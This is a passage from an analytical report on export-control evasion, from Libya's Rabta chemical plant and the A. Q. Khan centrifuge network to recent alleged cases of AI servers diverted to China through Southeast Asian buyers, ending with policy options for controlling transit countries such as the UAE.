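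Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January 1989. Twelve days later, searches of Imhausen and related addresses produced about 75 boxes of documents. The BND had meanwhile been comparing plans from the earlier boxes. Those for the supposed drug factory included airtight windows, gas-tight walls and heavily protected pipes, none of which were needed to make medicines. Plans for a neighbouring metal works showed equipment for making hollow bodies, probably shells and bombs. Neither set of plans was conclusive alone, but together they were hard to reconcile with a pharmaceutical project.

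Helms blamed the delay on officials who knew that their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The government said the early reports were too vague to act on and the law too narrow. Its explanation is convincing for much of the record, including the 1989 audit, but less so for the Moscow tip, which named the company, the cover location and the country. The government conceded that it would probably have acted earlier if its agencies had shared what they knew.

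Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of the company, pleaded guilty in June 1990 to breaking export law and evading tax, and a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years. Reports differ on what he admitted. TIME reported that he said he had realised soon after accepting the contract that it was for nerve gas. The news agency JTA reported that he would not say whether he knew, and later that he still maintained the plant was for medicines. JTA's version is probably right, since it fits the limited charges he pleaded guilty to. TIME also put the Libyan contract at $150 million and his profit at $12 million. The 32.4 million marks in the Hong Kong contract would have been only a small part of that total.

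Three of his staff went on trial the following year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*, the chief chemist received 16 months and a fine of more than $100,000, an engineer 14 months, and another designer a suspended 10-month sentence. One executive admitted in court that he had known since 1986 that the firm was helping Libya make poison gas.

The prosecutions came too late to stop production at Rabta. In March 1990 American officials said the plant had made up to 30 tons of mustard gas. The BND agreed about the mustard gas but doubted that the plant could make nerve agents. It said makeshift production methods had badly corroded the equipment.

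### Centrifuge parts made in Malaysia

Libya's uranium project used a different network. Gas centrifuges spin a uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need, and an enrichment plant requires thousands of them. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had built up his country's programme with parts from European middlemen, later confessed to selling the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

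Much of the public account comes from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). The report relies heavily on Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan and had obvious reasons to spread the blame. Tahir told the police that he first helped Khan in 1994 or 1995 by sending two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran. He said an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases.

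According to Tahir, Libyan officials asked Khan for centrifuges at a meeting in Istanbul in 1997. Further meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai. Some uranium gas and complete centrifuges from Pakistan went to Libya by air around 2001 and 2002. The network was also equipping a workshop in Libya to make parts that it could not buy elsewhere.

It had other parts made in Malaysia. In 2001 Tahir offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering, or Scope, which machined metal parts and had about 30 employees at its factory in Shah Alam. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s, joined as a consultant in April 2002 and set up the machines. The factory bought 300 tons of aluminium bars and tubes, which were not on any control list, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore.

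Scope sent the finished parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit. The police report counts 14 kinds of part in the factory's records but 12 in its conclusions. It also cites an August 2002 delivery note for a consignment that Tinner redirected from one Dubai company to another, so there may have been a fifth shipment.

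On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai to Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with Scope's logo. The police list more than 25,000 parts of nine kinds, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, the shipment was meant for a plant with over two thousand machines. It included no rotors, the fast-spinning parts that are hardest to make.

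Intelligence prompted the search, and Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* credits European intelligence officials with the interception. Officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 brought the case to the Malaysian police five weeks later. Tahir claimed that another supplier's goods for the Libyan workshop were on the same ship and went through untouched. He also said he sent Libya a consignment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived without trouble.

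The police concluded that Scope's managers had not known what they were making. Staff said that Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished and told them he was protecting trade secrets. He erased the drawings from the factory's computer and, when he left in October 2003, took its hard disk and his personnel file. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

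That makes the managers' ignorance plausible, although Tinner's secrecy might have made a more curious employer suspicious. The inquiry was also politically awkward because the prime minister had ordered it and his son, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, was the largest shareholder in Scope's parent company. The prime minister said he had told the police to act without fear or favour. In 2009 the US State Department announced sanctions on the parent company's chief executive, according to Surf Wiki's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*. Sanctions are administrative and do not establish guilt.

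The police said Scope had broken no Malaysian law because the country's atomic energy act did not cover such parts. Its export papers also appear to have been accurate, since they listed Dubai as the destination and the goods went there.

### Mayrow and the Dubai electronics trade

Iran often bought much smaller items through Dubai. In September 2008 the United States unsealed an indictment in Miami against eight people and eight companies in a network around Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai import-export firm. The Department of Justice alleged that they had illegally exported goods to Iran including 345 satellite navigation systems and 12,000 microcontrollers, which are cheap programmable chips of the kind found in household appliances.

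According to the Institute for Science and International Security's study of the indictment, two Mayrow executives allegedly used the company as the centre of linked trading networks in Dubai and Malaysia. They also held posts at other Dubai companies in the network. The defendants are accused of lying in declarations to American suppliers about who would use the goods. The Institute stressed that no court had tested these allegations.

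The case grew out of an inquiry into American-made goods in explosive devices used against coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Investigators worked backwards from the bombs, an approach that researchers later applied to Western parts in Russian weapons. The trade mattered because the 12,000 microcontrollers were of specific types that had turned up in bombs in Iraq, but this does not prove that any of them ended up in a bomb.

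BIS announced that the government had broken up the ring. Export Law Blog's *Federal Indictment Targets Mayrow Network Exports to Iran* (2008) mocked the announcement, pointing out that the defendants had only been indicted. All sixteen were based abroad. The more immediate measure was adding the network's members to the Entity List. The US government statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Additional U.S. Actions Against Iran's Proliferation Activities* (2008) counts more than 100 additions, while FreightWaves' *Feds bust up Iranian export ring involved in IED making* reports 75. The difference may only reflect how each count treated companies with several names or addresses.

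### The Tehran computing cluster, 2007

The closest predecessor of today's AI chip cases came to light because a research centre at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran announced on its website in late 2007 that it had built Iran's fastest computer. The centre had joined ordinary servers containing Opteron processors from the American company AMD into a cluster, a group of machines that share one large calculation. It said it would use the system for weather forecasting.

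insideHPC's *Iran claims supercomputer; AMD denies violating trade sanctions* (2007) gives the size as 216 processor cores with a claimed peak of 860 gigaflops, or 860 billion calculations a second. Some outlets wrote 216 processors, which would mean more cores, since one processor could contain two. The claimed speed works out at about four gigaflops a core, which was reasonable for an Opteron of the time, so cores is probably correct. It was a small supercomputer even then.

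American sanctions barred the sale of these processors to Iran. IT Latest News' *Iranians claim to have built Opteron-based supercomputer* (2007) reported that AMD said it had not authorised any shipments there, "directly or indirectly". The research centre had posted photographs, one of which showed a man working on the cluster in front of a stack of boxes with "U.A.E." and a name handwritten on them. IT World Canada's *Iranian HPC centre pulls Opteron photos from site* reported that the name matched that of an authorised AMD distributor in the United Arab Emirates. The centre soon removed the whole gallery from its site.

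The photograph suggests that the goods came through the Emirates, but it doesn't show who sold them to Iran. The distributor could have lawfully sold the goods to a local company that then sent them on, or someone could have reused the box.

AMD chips turned up in Iran again within two years. TahawulTech's *Iran says AMD chips used in its rocket research* reported that Iran's Aerospace Research Institute had described a cluster of Opterons that had grown from 32 cores to 96. AMD told Computerworld that its contracts forbade authorised distributors to ship to Iran, and that it would pass the information on to BIS. Those contracts bound the distributors but not their customers. In both cases AMD seems to have learned of the diversion from the Iranian institute's own website.

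These clusters show that controlling finished supercomputers was no longer enough, because a buyer could collect standard processors in small lots and connect them at home. The Opterons were forbidden because of their destination, and AMD could sell the same chips freely in much of the world. Advanced AI chips are themselves controlled for many destinations, and far fewer of them are needed to provide much more computing power, but they pass through similar chains of distributors and resellers.

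### What had changed since the Soviet chains

Bruchhausen's agents had to describe computers as "electrical" goods because an accurate description would have shown that the computers needed a licence. Much of what went to Rabta, and everything that Scope made, could be shipped under an accurate description. The deception mainly concerned who would use the goods and what they would be assembled into.

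The Soviet networks generally moved finished equipment through third countries, but Khan's network sent metal, machine tools and an engineer to Malaysia and made the sensitive parts in a factory there. The visible transactions were an order for aluminium bars in Singapore and sales of lathes in Britain and France. Malaysia had no law against exporting the parts at the time, though both it and the Emirates later passed export-control laws.

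The trading hubs had also become more convenient. Dubai had no controls comparable to those of West Germany, the first stop for much of the Soviet trade. It had free-trade zones, which goods can enter and leave without going through the host country's normal import procedures, so local customs officers may know little about what has arrived or who has taken it away. The AMD distributor named on the boxes in Tehran was registered in such a zone.

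Licensing officers had little chance of catching any of this because they see one exporter's order at a time, and only if the exporter applies. West Germany alone handled about 15 million export consignments a year. Rabta was suspicious because it combined a drug factory with gas-tight walls and a metal works that could make bomb casings, but only the people running the project saw all the orders. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board likewise said its experts could not tell what the centrifuge parts were for without a large share of the whole assembly.

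Intelligence services could instead start by investigating the project itself. A satellite could photograph the building site at Rabta regardless of what was written on the freight papers. The Los Angeles Times article *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant* cites American officials as saying that some of the information about Imhausen came from intercepted communications. Once an agency knew that Libya was building a particular plant and who was buying for it, it could work out what a shipment of pumps or aluminium rings might be for.

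In November 1988 the BND told the government that its information on Imhausen was reliable but that prosecutors couldn't use it as evidence, because doing so would expose its sources. Investigators had to prove the case again from the company's own files.

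## How AI chips are diverted to China

The research centre in Tehran that built a cluster from AMD processors in 2007 probably needed only about a hundred. Chinese buyers now want AI chips by the thousand, usually already installed in servers. In recent American cases, prosecutors allege that companies bought such servers for themselves or for customers in Southeast Asia, had them delivered to a permitted country and then sent them on to China.

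### The controls since 2022

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then released the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links that kept them outside the rule.

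In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of link speed with tests of computing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences as well. BIS also began to require a licence for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the buyer was located, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the licence requirement by ordering the chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

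In December 2025, the Trump administration changed policy and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its better chips, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

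Even after the decision, a seller needs a licence to sell the H200 to a particular Chinese buyer, so sending the chip to China through a third country without one remains illegal. The older A100 and H100 also need a licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remain barred.

The approvals give some idea of the demand. About two dozen Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s or build them into servers. They could have taken hundreds of thousands of chips, but lawful sales seem to have supplied few or none. Other companies had no permission, and nobody could lawfully buy a Blackwell chip. These chips are among the best available for training large AI models, so Chinese customers have good reason to pay more than the normal price. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the people accused in a failed attempt to buy servers in a Thai company's name exchanged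 messages about what the chips were worth in China.

### How an AI server is sold

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mostly in Asia, to manufacture them. Server builders such as Super Micro Computer and Hewlett Packard Enterprise install the chips in servers, along with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs. The builder may sell the server directly to the company that will run it, or to a distributor, which supplies smaller resellers. Resellers assemble systems for particular customers and may also install and support them.

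Each company in this channel knows its own customer but usually knows much less about later buyers. Nvidia knows which server builder bought a chip but may not know who bought the finished server. It told Reuters that it expects its partners to follow strict compliance "at every level", according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. This leaves much of the checking to companies that profit from the sale.

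A server builder can lose track of a machine at the first sale. If the buyer is a reseller in California, the sale is domestic, and the builder has only the reseller's word about the final customer. The reseller then arranges the export through a freight forwarder, which often has no contract with the builder. If someone repacks the server in a plain box, nobody can identify it from the outside.

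A server builder that sells directly to a foreign company can better track where its servers go, because its own staff can ask about their destination and visit the building. But if the company is a pass-through buyer, the servers may have already left the warehouse the builder is monitoring. The builder's controls also depend on its employees, and prosecutors say that in the largest case so far, two employees helped divert the servers.

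### Super Micro and Company-1

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers made by the Californian company Super Micro (also written Supermicro). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company confirmed its connection with all three men in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

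Only Sun has pleaded guilty, so the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, The Indian Express reported. They say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The indictment calls this pass-through buyer Company-1.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the route. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export them there.

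The stop in Taiwan would not have looked odd, because Super Micro manufactures there as well as in the United States and the Netherlands, and it routinely moved servers between its sites. The declared sale to Company-1 was also plausible, provided that the company had somewhere to run the servers.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) uses the indictment to describe what happened inside the company. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants allegedly staged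 non-working replicas of the servers for company auditors and, later, for a Commerce Department inspector.

If these allegations are true, the compliance staff noticed that the buyer had too little space for its servers, which is an obvious reason to stop a sale. But the people they had to persuade included a founder of the company, and some of the replies to their questions came from the men who had organised the orders.

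Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI programme, and lists Alibaba as one of several final customers. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the identification may be right but is much weaker evidence than a court filing. Alibaba denied any business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers and said that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. When Quartz (2026) covered the report in May, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

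### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in violation of export law between late April and mid-May 2025.

Many news reports treated all $2.5 billion as diverted. Scannell (2026) did so in the first sentence of *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, and AsiaOne's version of the Reuters story gave that figure as the minimum. Officials encouraged this reading. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official described a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to buyers in China.

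The announcement's detailed account says that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction and that "massive quantities" went to China, but it gives no total for the diversions. Super Micro assembled many, but not all, of the servers in the United States, and the $510 million covers only American-assembled machines. Company-1 might also have kept or lawfully resold some of the servers.

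On the prosecutors' account, the value diverted is between $510 million and $2.5 billion. It is probably well above $510 million, because that figure covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran for about two years. The trial may produce a better estimate, since invoices and shipping records should show how many servers left Company-1's warehouses.

The number of servers is also uncertain. An FBI official in New York said "hundreds" of servers were diverted, but the same announcement alleges that the defendants staged "thousands" of dummies. If $510 million bought fewer than a thousand servers, each cost more than half a million dollars on average. In another case, described below, a buyer ordered H100 servers for about $282,000 each. Servers with B200 chips cost more, but "hundreds" still looks too low.

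The $2.5 billion in sales to this one customer made up one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Super Micro might be expected to know such a large customer well, and it also had a good commercial reason to keep it.

### Sun's plea and the company's position

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three charges announced in March.

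A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Nobody has disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate, but he would have time to testify against Liaw before sentencing.

Sun's guilty plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Chang has not appeared in court.

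Super Micro is not a defendant and presents itself as a victim. When the charges became public, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. None of the three is still connected with the company. Its independent directors then hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigation had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme. The investigation also did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places.

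The finding about "current" managers does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The finding of no direct sales to restricted buyers is compatible with the charges, because prosecutors allege that the servers went through Company-1. The company also dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, but did not say what they had done.

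In an earlier internal inquiry in 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and also found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged diversions were going on at the time. The review may have covered too few transactions, or the papers may have looked correct. If prosecutors are right about the false records, a review of documents alone would have had trouble finding the diversions.

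Investigations continue in the United States and Taiwan. The Securities and Exchange Commission has asked Super Micro for documents about its customers, including the one in the indictment. In July, Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company. Taiwan later indicted nine people for smuggling Nvidia's B300 chips.

### Janford, Operation Gatekeeper and Lui

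Smaller cases began with purchases inside the United States. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. They allege that two of its operators, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, worked with a student, Jing Chen, to find customers in China and then order Nvidia chips through Janford. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of the chips. Prosecutors say his company was licensed to sell Nvidia products (Gerut, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, 2025). Law enforcement stopped the last two of the group's four shipments.

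The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. The Wire China notes that President Trump's decision on H200 sales, announced the same day, overshadowed the case. The department said Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using papers that hid what the goods were and where they were going. That is closer to ordinary smuggling than to the Super Micro scheme, in which the first delivery allegedly went to the declared buyer.

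Greg Lui's case is larger and fits the pattern of diversion better. Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought more than $300 million worth of servers from American manufacturers, claiming they were for permitted users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. At the time, exporting these servers to either country did not require a licence. Freight companies then allegedly sent them on to China, and the FBI said the Chinese government was the customer.

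In one alleged example, Lui told an associate in January 2024 that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). He attached a compliance form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send the servers to restricted destinations. Later that month he ordered 27 of them for about $7.6 million.

A packing list recorded the shipment of the 27 servers from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one of Lui's associates allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. It is unclear why anyone would have told an official this, but the email, if genuine, is unusually direct evidence of where the servers went.

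This order accounts for about 2.5 per cent of the alleged total, so prosecutors will need other records for the rest. They also cite payments of more than $176 million to Earthmade from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. These payments cannot be added to the $300 million, which is the value of the servers.

| Case | Goods | Value | Route | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
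| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips allegedly delivered; 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers with H100 chips stopped | Millions of dollars | United States, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Evading export controls, smuggling, money laundering | Prosecutors charged four men in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | United States to China and Hong Kong | Smuggling and unlawful exports; conspiracy in the case of two other men | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; charges against the two others announced that December |
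| Lui | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | More than $300 million | United States, Malaysia or Singapore, China | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Grand jury indictment in September 2026; arrest on 1 October |

### Comparison with the earlier chains

Many of these methods resemble those of Werner Bruchhausen, the West German trader who supplied Moscow in the 1970s. Janford and Earthmade allegedly bought AI chips from inside the United States, as his Californian companies had bought electronics. Shipments went through Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, as Bruchhausen's had gone through West Germany, and deliveries of American computers to these places attracted little attention.

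Chinese buyers now seem to rely on brokers who know the server trade, much as the Soviet trade ministry relied on private traders. Investigators still depend on people inside the networks. If Sun testifies, he could be as useful to them as Bruchhausen's manager Hans-Jürgen Koenig was.

There is less sign today of a body like the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, with its list of requests. In the Janford case, the accused allegedly looked for customers themselves. Some final buyers may be private companies that need computing power for their own products, but Lui's alleged sales to the Chinese government suggest that state buyers use the same kind of broker. The purchase of AI chips through a third country is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of who wants them or why.

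Bruchhausen's network bought goods worth very roughly $50 million in today's money over four years. Company-1 bought about fifty times as much in two years.

Soviet engineers could learn a good deal by taking apart a single computer, but a Chinese company that wants to train a large AI model needs thousands of chips working together, and must buy more as better ones appear. A diverter therefore has to move large quantities repeatedly, which creates more orders, payments and deliveries for investigators to find.

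The alleged role of insiders at the seller is partly new. Liaw and Chang are accused of deceiving their own company's compliance staff. Someone in their position would know what the staff were going to ask and could help the customer prepare answers. Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen was also an insider, but he ran the company that supplied Libya's poison-gas plant, so he had no need to deceive its management. Bruchhausen and the buyers of AMD's processors were outsiders who had to mislead the manufacturer or buy further down the distribution chain.

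AI servers also need much more support than most of the goods in the older cases. One server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need about 10 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 8,000 American homes. Soviet computer buyers did not need that much power for a large order. The servers also need fast networking equipment to work as one system, and staff to replace parts that fail.

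This gives enforcers a way to check a buyer's claims. A company that has bought a thousand AI servers should have a suitable building, an electricity contract and network switches on order. The false leases alleged in the Super Micro indictment suggest that the defendants expected someone to check. Power is much less of an obstacle once the servers reach China, where a large data-centre operator will already have electricity and engineers. The operator may still have trouble getting spare parts and technical help from the manufacturer, whose support staff could ask for the serial number of a server recorded as being in Southeast Asia.

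## Choosing which transit countries to control

When the California reseller Greg Lui allegedly sent 27 AI servers to Malaysia in January 2024, he needed no licence to export them there. A licence requirement would have let an American official question the sale before the servers left, but it would also have made every honest Malaysian buyer wait for approval.

A government can leave transit countries uncontrolled and rely on catching offenders, require licences for exports to the riskiest countries, or require them for nearly the whole world and exempt a few close allies. Leaving transit countries uncontrolled burdens honest traders least. Targeting the riskiest countries works only if officials pick the right ones and diverters can't easily switch to others. Near-universal licensing leaves fewer gaps, but it treats many friendly governments as suspects and gives officials far more applications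 to read. Since the 1980s the United States has tried or proposed versions of all three.

### Who becomes a transit country

The political scientist Bryan Early found that a country's allies are often among those that undermine its sanctions the most. His *Trading with Sanctioned States* (2009) examined 76 episodes of sanctions between 1950 and 1990, of which the United States led 72 per cent.

For each year of each episode, Early classed a country as a "sanctions buster" if its imports from the target or exports to it grew at least 5 percentage points faster than before the sanctions, and it accounted for at least 5 per cent of the target's total trade. Of 63,778 observations, 1,495 (2.3 per cent) met both conditions. He then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a country changed its odds of being a sanctions buster, with the others held constant.

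A defence pact with the country imposing sanctions multiplied a country's odds of busting them by 1.39. That would raise an average chance of 2.3 per cent to about 3.2 per cent, a modest effect but the opposite of what most people would predict. The size of the country's economy mattered much more, with an increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds by 3.82. Open economies and those that already traded heavily with the target were also more likely to bust sanctions.

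Early's explanation is that sanctions remove competitors from a market, and companies in other countries move in to profit. An ally's government can let them do so because it expects Washington to value the alliance more than the sanctions. A later article, *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early, 2012), adds that allies cooperate when they lose little by doing so, but rely on the alliance to protect their trade with the target when that trade is valuable.

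Early calculated how likely a major power was to bust sanctions, depending on its commercial incentives and political interests. With weak commercial incentives the chance was about 1 per cent, whether or not the government had political reasons to help the target. With strong commercial incentives it was 21 per cent if the government had political reasons not to bust the sanctions and 24 per cent if it had political reasons to do so. The comparison probably overstates the role of profit, because his "strong incentives" case also assumes that the two countries are democracies and share a colonial past.

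These figures also cover more than diversion, because they include recorded trade in all kinds of goods, much of it lawful where it took place, such as Japan's with Cuba. They largely omit smuggling, which is Early's explanation for why countries bordering the target appeared unlikely to be sanctions busters. His results are therefore a better guide to where traders will set up business than to how many controlled goods get through.

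The United Arab Emirates is the main example of a transit country in Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015). It signed a defence pact with the United States in 1994 and had a territorial dispute with Iran, yet its trade with Iran kept growing. The book describes Dubai as having more than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses, with over 200 ships leaving for Iran each day. American companies opened offices there partly to reach Iranian customers. Early argues that US officials had known about this since the early 1980s and tolerated it for the sake of the alliance.

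Traders gathered in Dubai because other traders were already there, along with banks that asked few questions and shippers who knew the route. Early infers that only a few countries will become major sanctions busters in any one episode. This supports naming specific countries, since a short list could cover much of the trade. But he warns that if the United States cuts off one of them, others may be ready to replace it.

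*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, a 2014 essay by Early in Cato Unbound, reports results from nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Support from a single sanctions-busting trading partner made sanctions meant to change a government's behaviour 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year. That percentage does not carry over to AI chip controls, which have the narrower aim of limiting computing power.

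*Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?* summarises a more recent study of countries that host American troops. Larger and longer deployments were associated with less sanctions busting, but only in countries that had a formal defence pact with the United States. A pact alone may protect a government that busts sanctions, but adding a large garrison may give Washington enough influence to object.

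### Easier licences for neutral states

In the 1980s the United States tried to persuade countries outside CoCom to adopt export controls by offering them easier licensing. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, then the main American export control law, required the government to negotiate with these countries and to give any that adopted controls equivalent to CoCom's the same licensing treatment as a member. According to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study, this included a general licence for less sensitive goods and automatic approval of other applications after 15 or 30 days.

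In return, the United States asked governments to stop unauthorised re-exports of CoCom goods to the Soviet bloc, monitor how Soviet users employed the goods they did receive, control comparable products made by their own companies, and help with enforcement. Austria, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand reached agreements or less formal arrangements. The panel found that none of the agreements concluded by 1987 came close to meeting every American condition. The European neutrals controlled selected categories of goods from CoCom countries but generally did not control their own products.

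The United States was also slow to deliver the benefits it had promised. Another part of the law offered a larger reward, under which most exports to a country with a certified control system would need no licence. By 1991, the National Academies reported, the executive branch had not certified a single country, even within CoCom. A finance minister deciding whether to hire more customs inspectors had little reason to count on that reward.

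Sweden's seizure of part of Richard Müller's shipment of VAX computers is better evidence of what it was willing to do than the agreements, which record what governments promised. CoCom's reviewers put Singapore and Malaysia, by contrast, among the countries that did not share CoCom's aims and had few or no controls.

The 1987 panel thought that many governments, especially neutral ones outside Europe, would not join without inducements. It also thought that as more countries adopted common controls, a country that stayed outside could earn more as "an island of unrestricted trading activity". Inducements alone would therefore not be enough, and the panel's remedy was for all the other countries to strictly restrict exports to the one that stayed out.

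### A threatened list and the Emirati law

In February 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to threats. Its *Country Group C* (2007) suggested a new category, "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Exports to a listed country might need more licences, and applications could face longer checks and more refusals. The criteria included the volume of goods passing through, weak controls, a proven inability to stop diversion and a government unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments. Another criterion was that the government was not directly involved in diversion, presumably because direct involvement would call for harsher treatment.

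The notice named no country, but observers assumed the Emirates were the target. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against weapons proliferation, supported the list in its *Comments on the U.S. Commerce Department’s Proposed Country Group C*. It cited more than two decades of diversion through the Emirates, including most of A. Q. Khan's nuclear trade.

The threat seems to have worked within weeks. Burns (2007), a lawyer who blogged about export controls, quoted a March Financial Times report that a senior Commerce official had told colleagues the Emirates would stay off the list. The Emirati cabinet had just approved a draft export-control law. Burns wondered, half-jokingly, whether Halliburton's recent decision to move its head office to Dubai had also helped.

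The Emirati president issued the law on 31 August 2007, the state news agency WAM (2007) reported. It allowed the authorities to restrict imports, exports and re-exports on national security or foreign policy grounds. According to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, an official said the part on strategic goods, which also covered transit and transshipment, followed Singapore's law because the Emirates saw themselves as a similar trading hub. Iran objected publicly, which Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* interpreted as an implicit admission that controlled goods were reaching Iran through the Emirates, since the law did not ban ordinary trade.

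Enforcement came more slowly. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* found that the government had tightened its controls but that "obvious loopholes and enforcement issues" remained. It attributed these to the profits from trade and limited enforcement capacity, and suggested that leaders may also have lacked the will to confront Iran. By 2014 Early thought the United States had won at least partial Emirati cooperation against Iran, though he considered such cooperation difficult and costly to get.

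The Emirates' written rules now look strong. According to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, permit requirements also apply in the free-trade zones, which matters because Khan's network and many Iranian buyers worked through Dubai. Yet between February and July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned dozens of companies, people and ships based in the Emirates, according to Chambers. Those sanctions show that the hub was still in use eighteen years after the statute, but they do not prove that Emirati officials ignored their own law, since American sanctions also cover trade that the Emirates allow.

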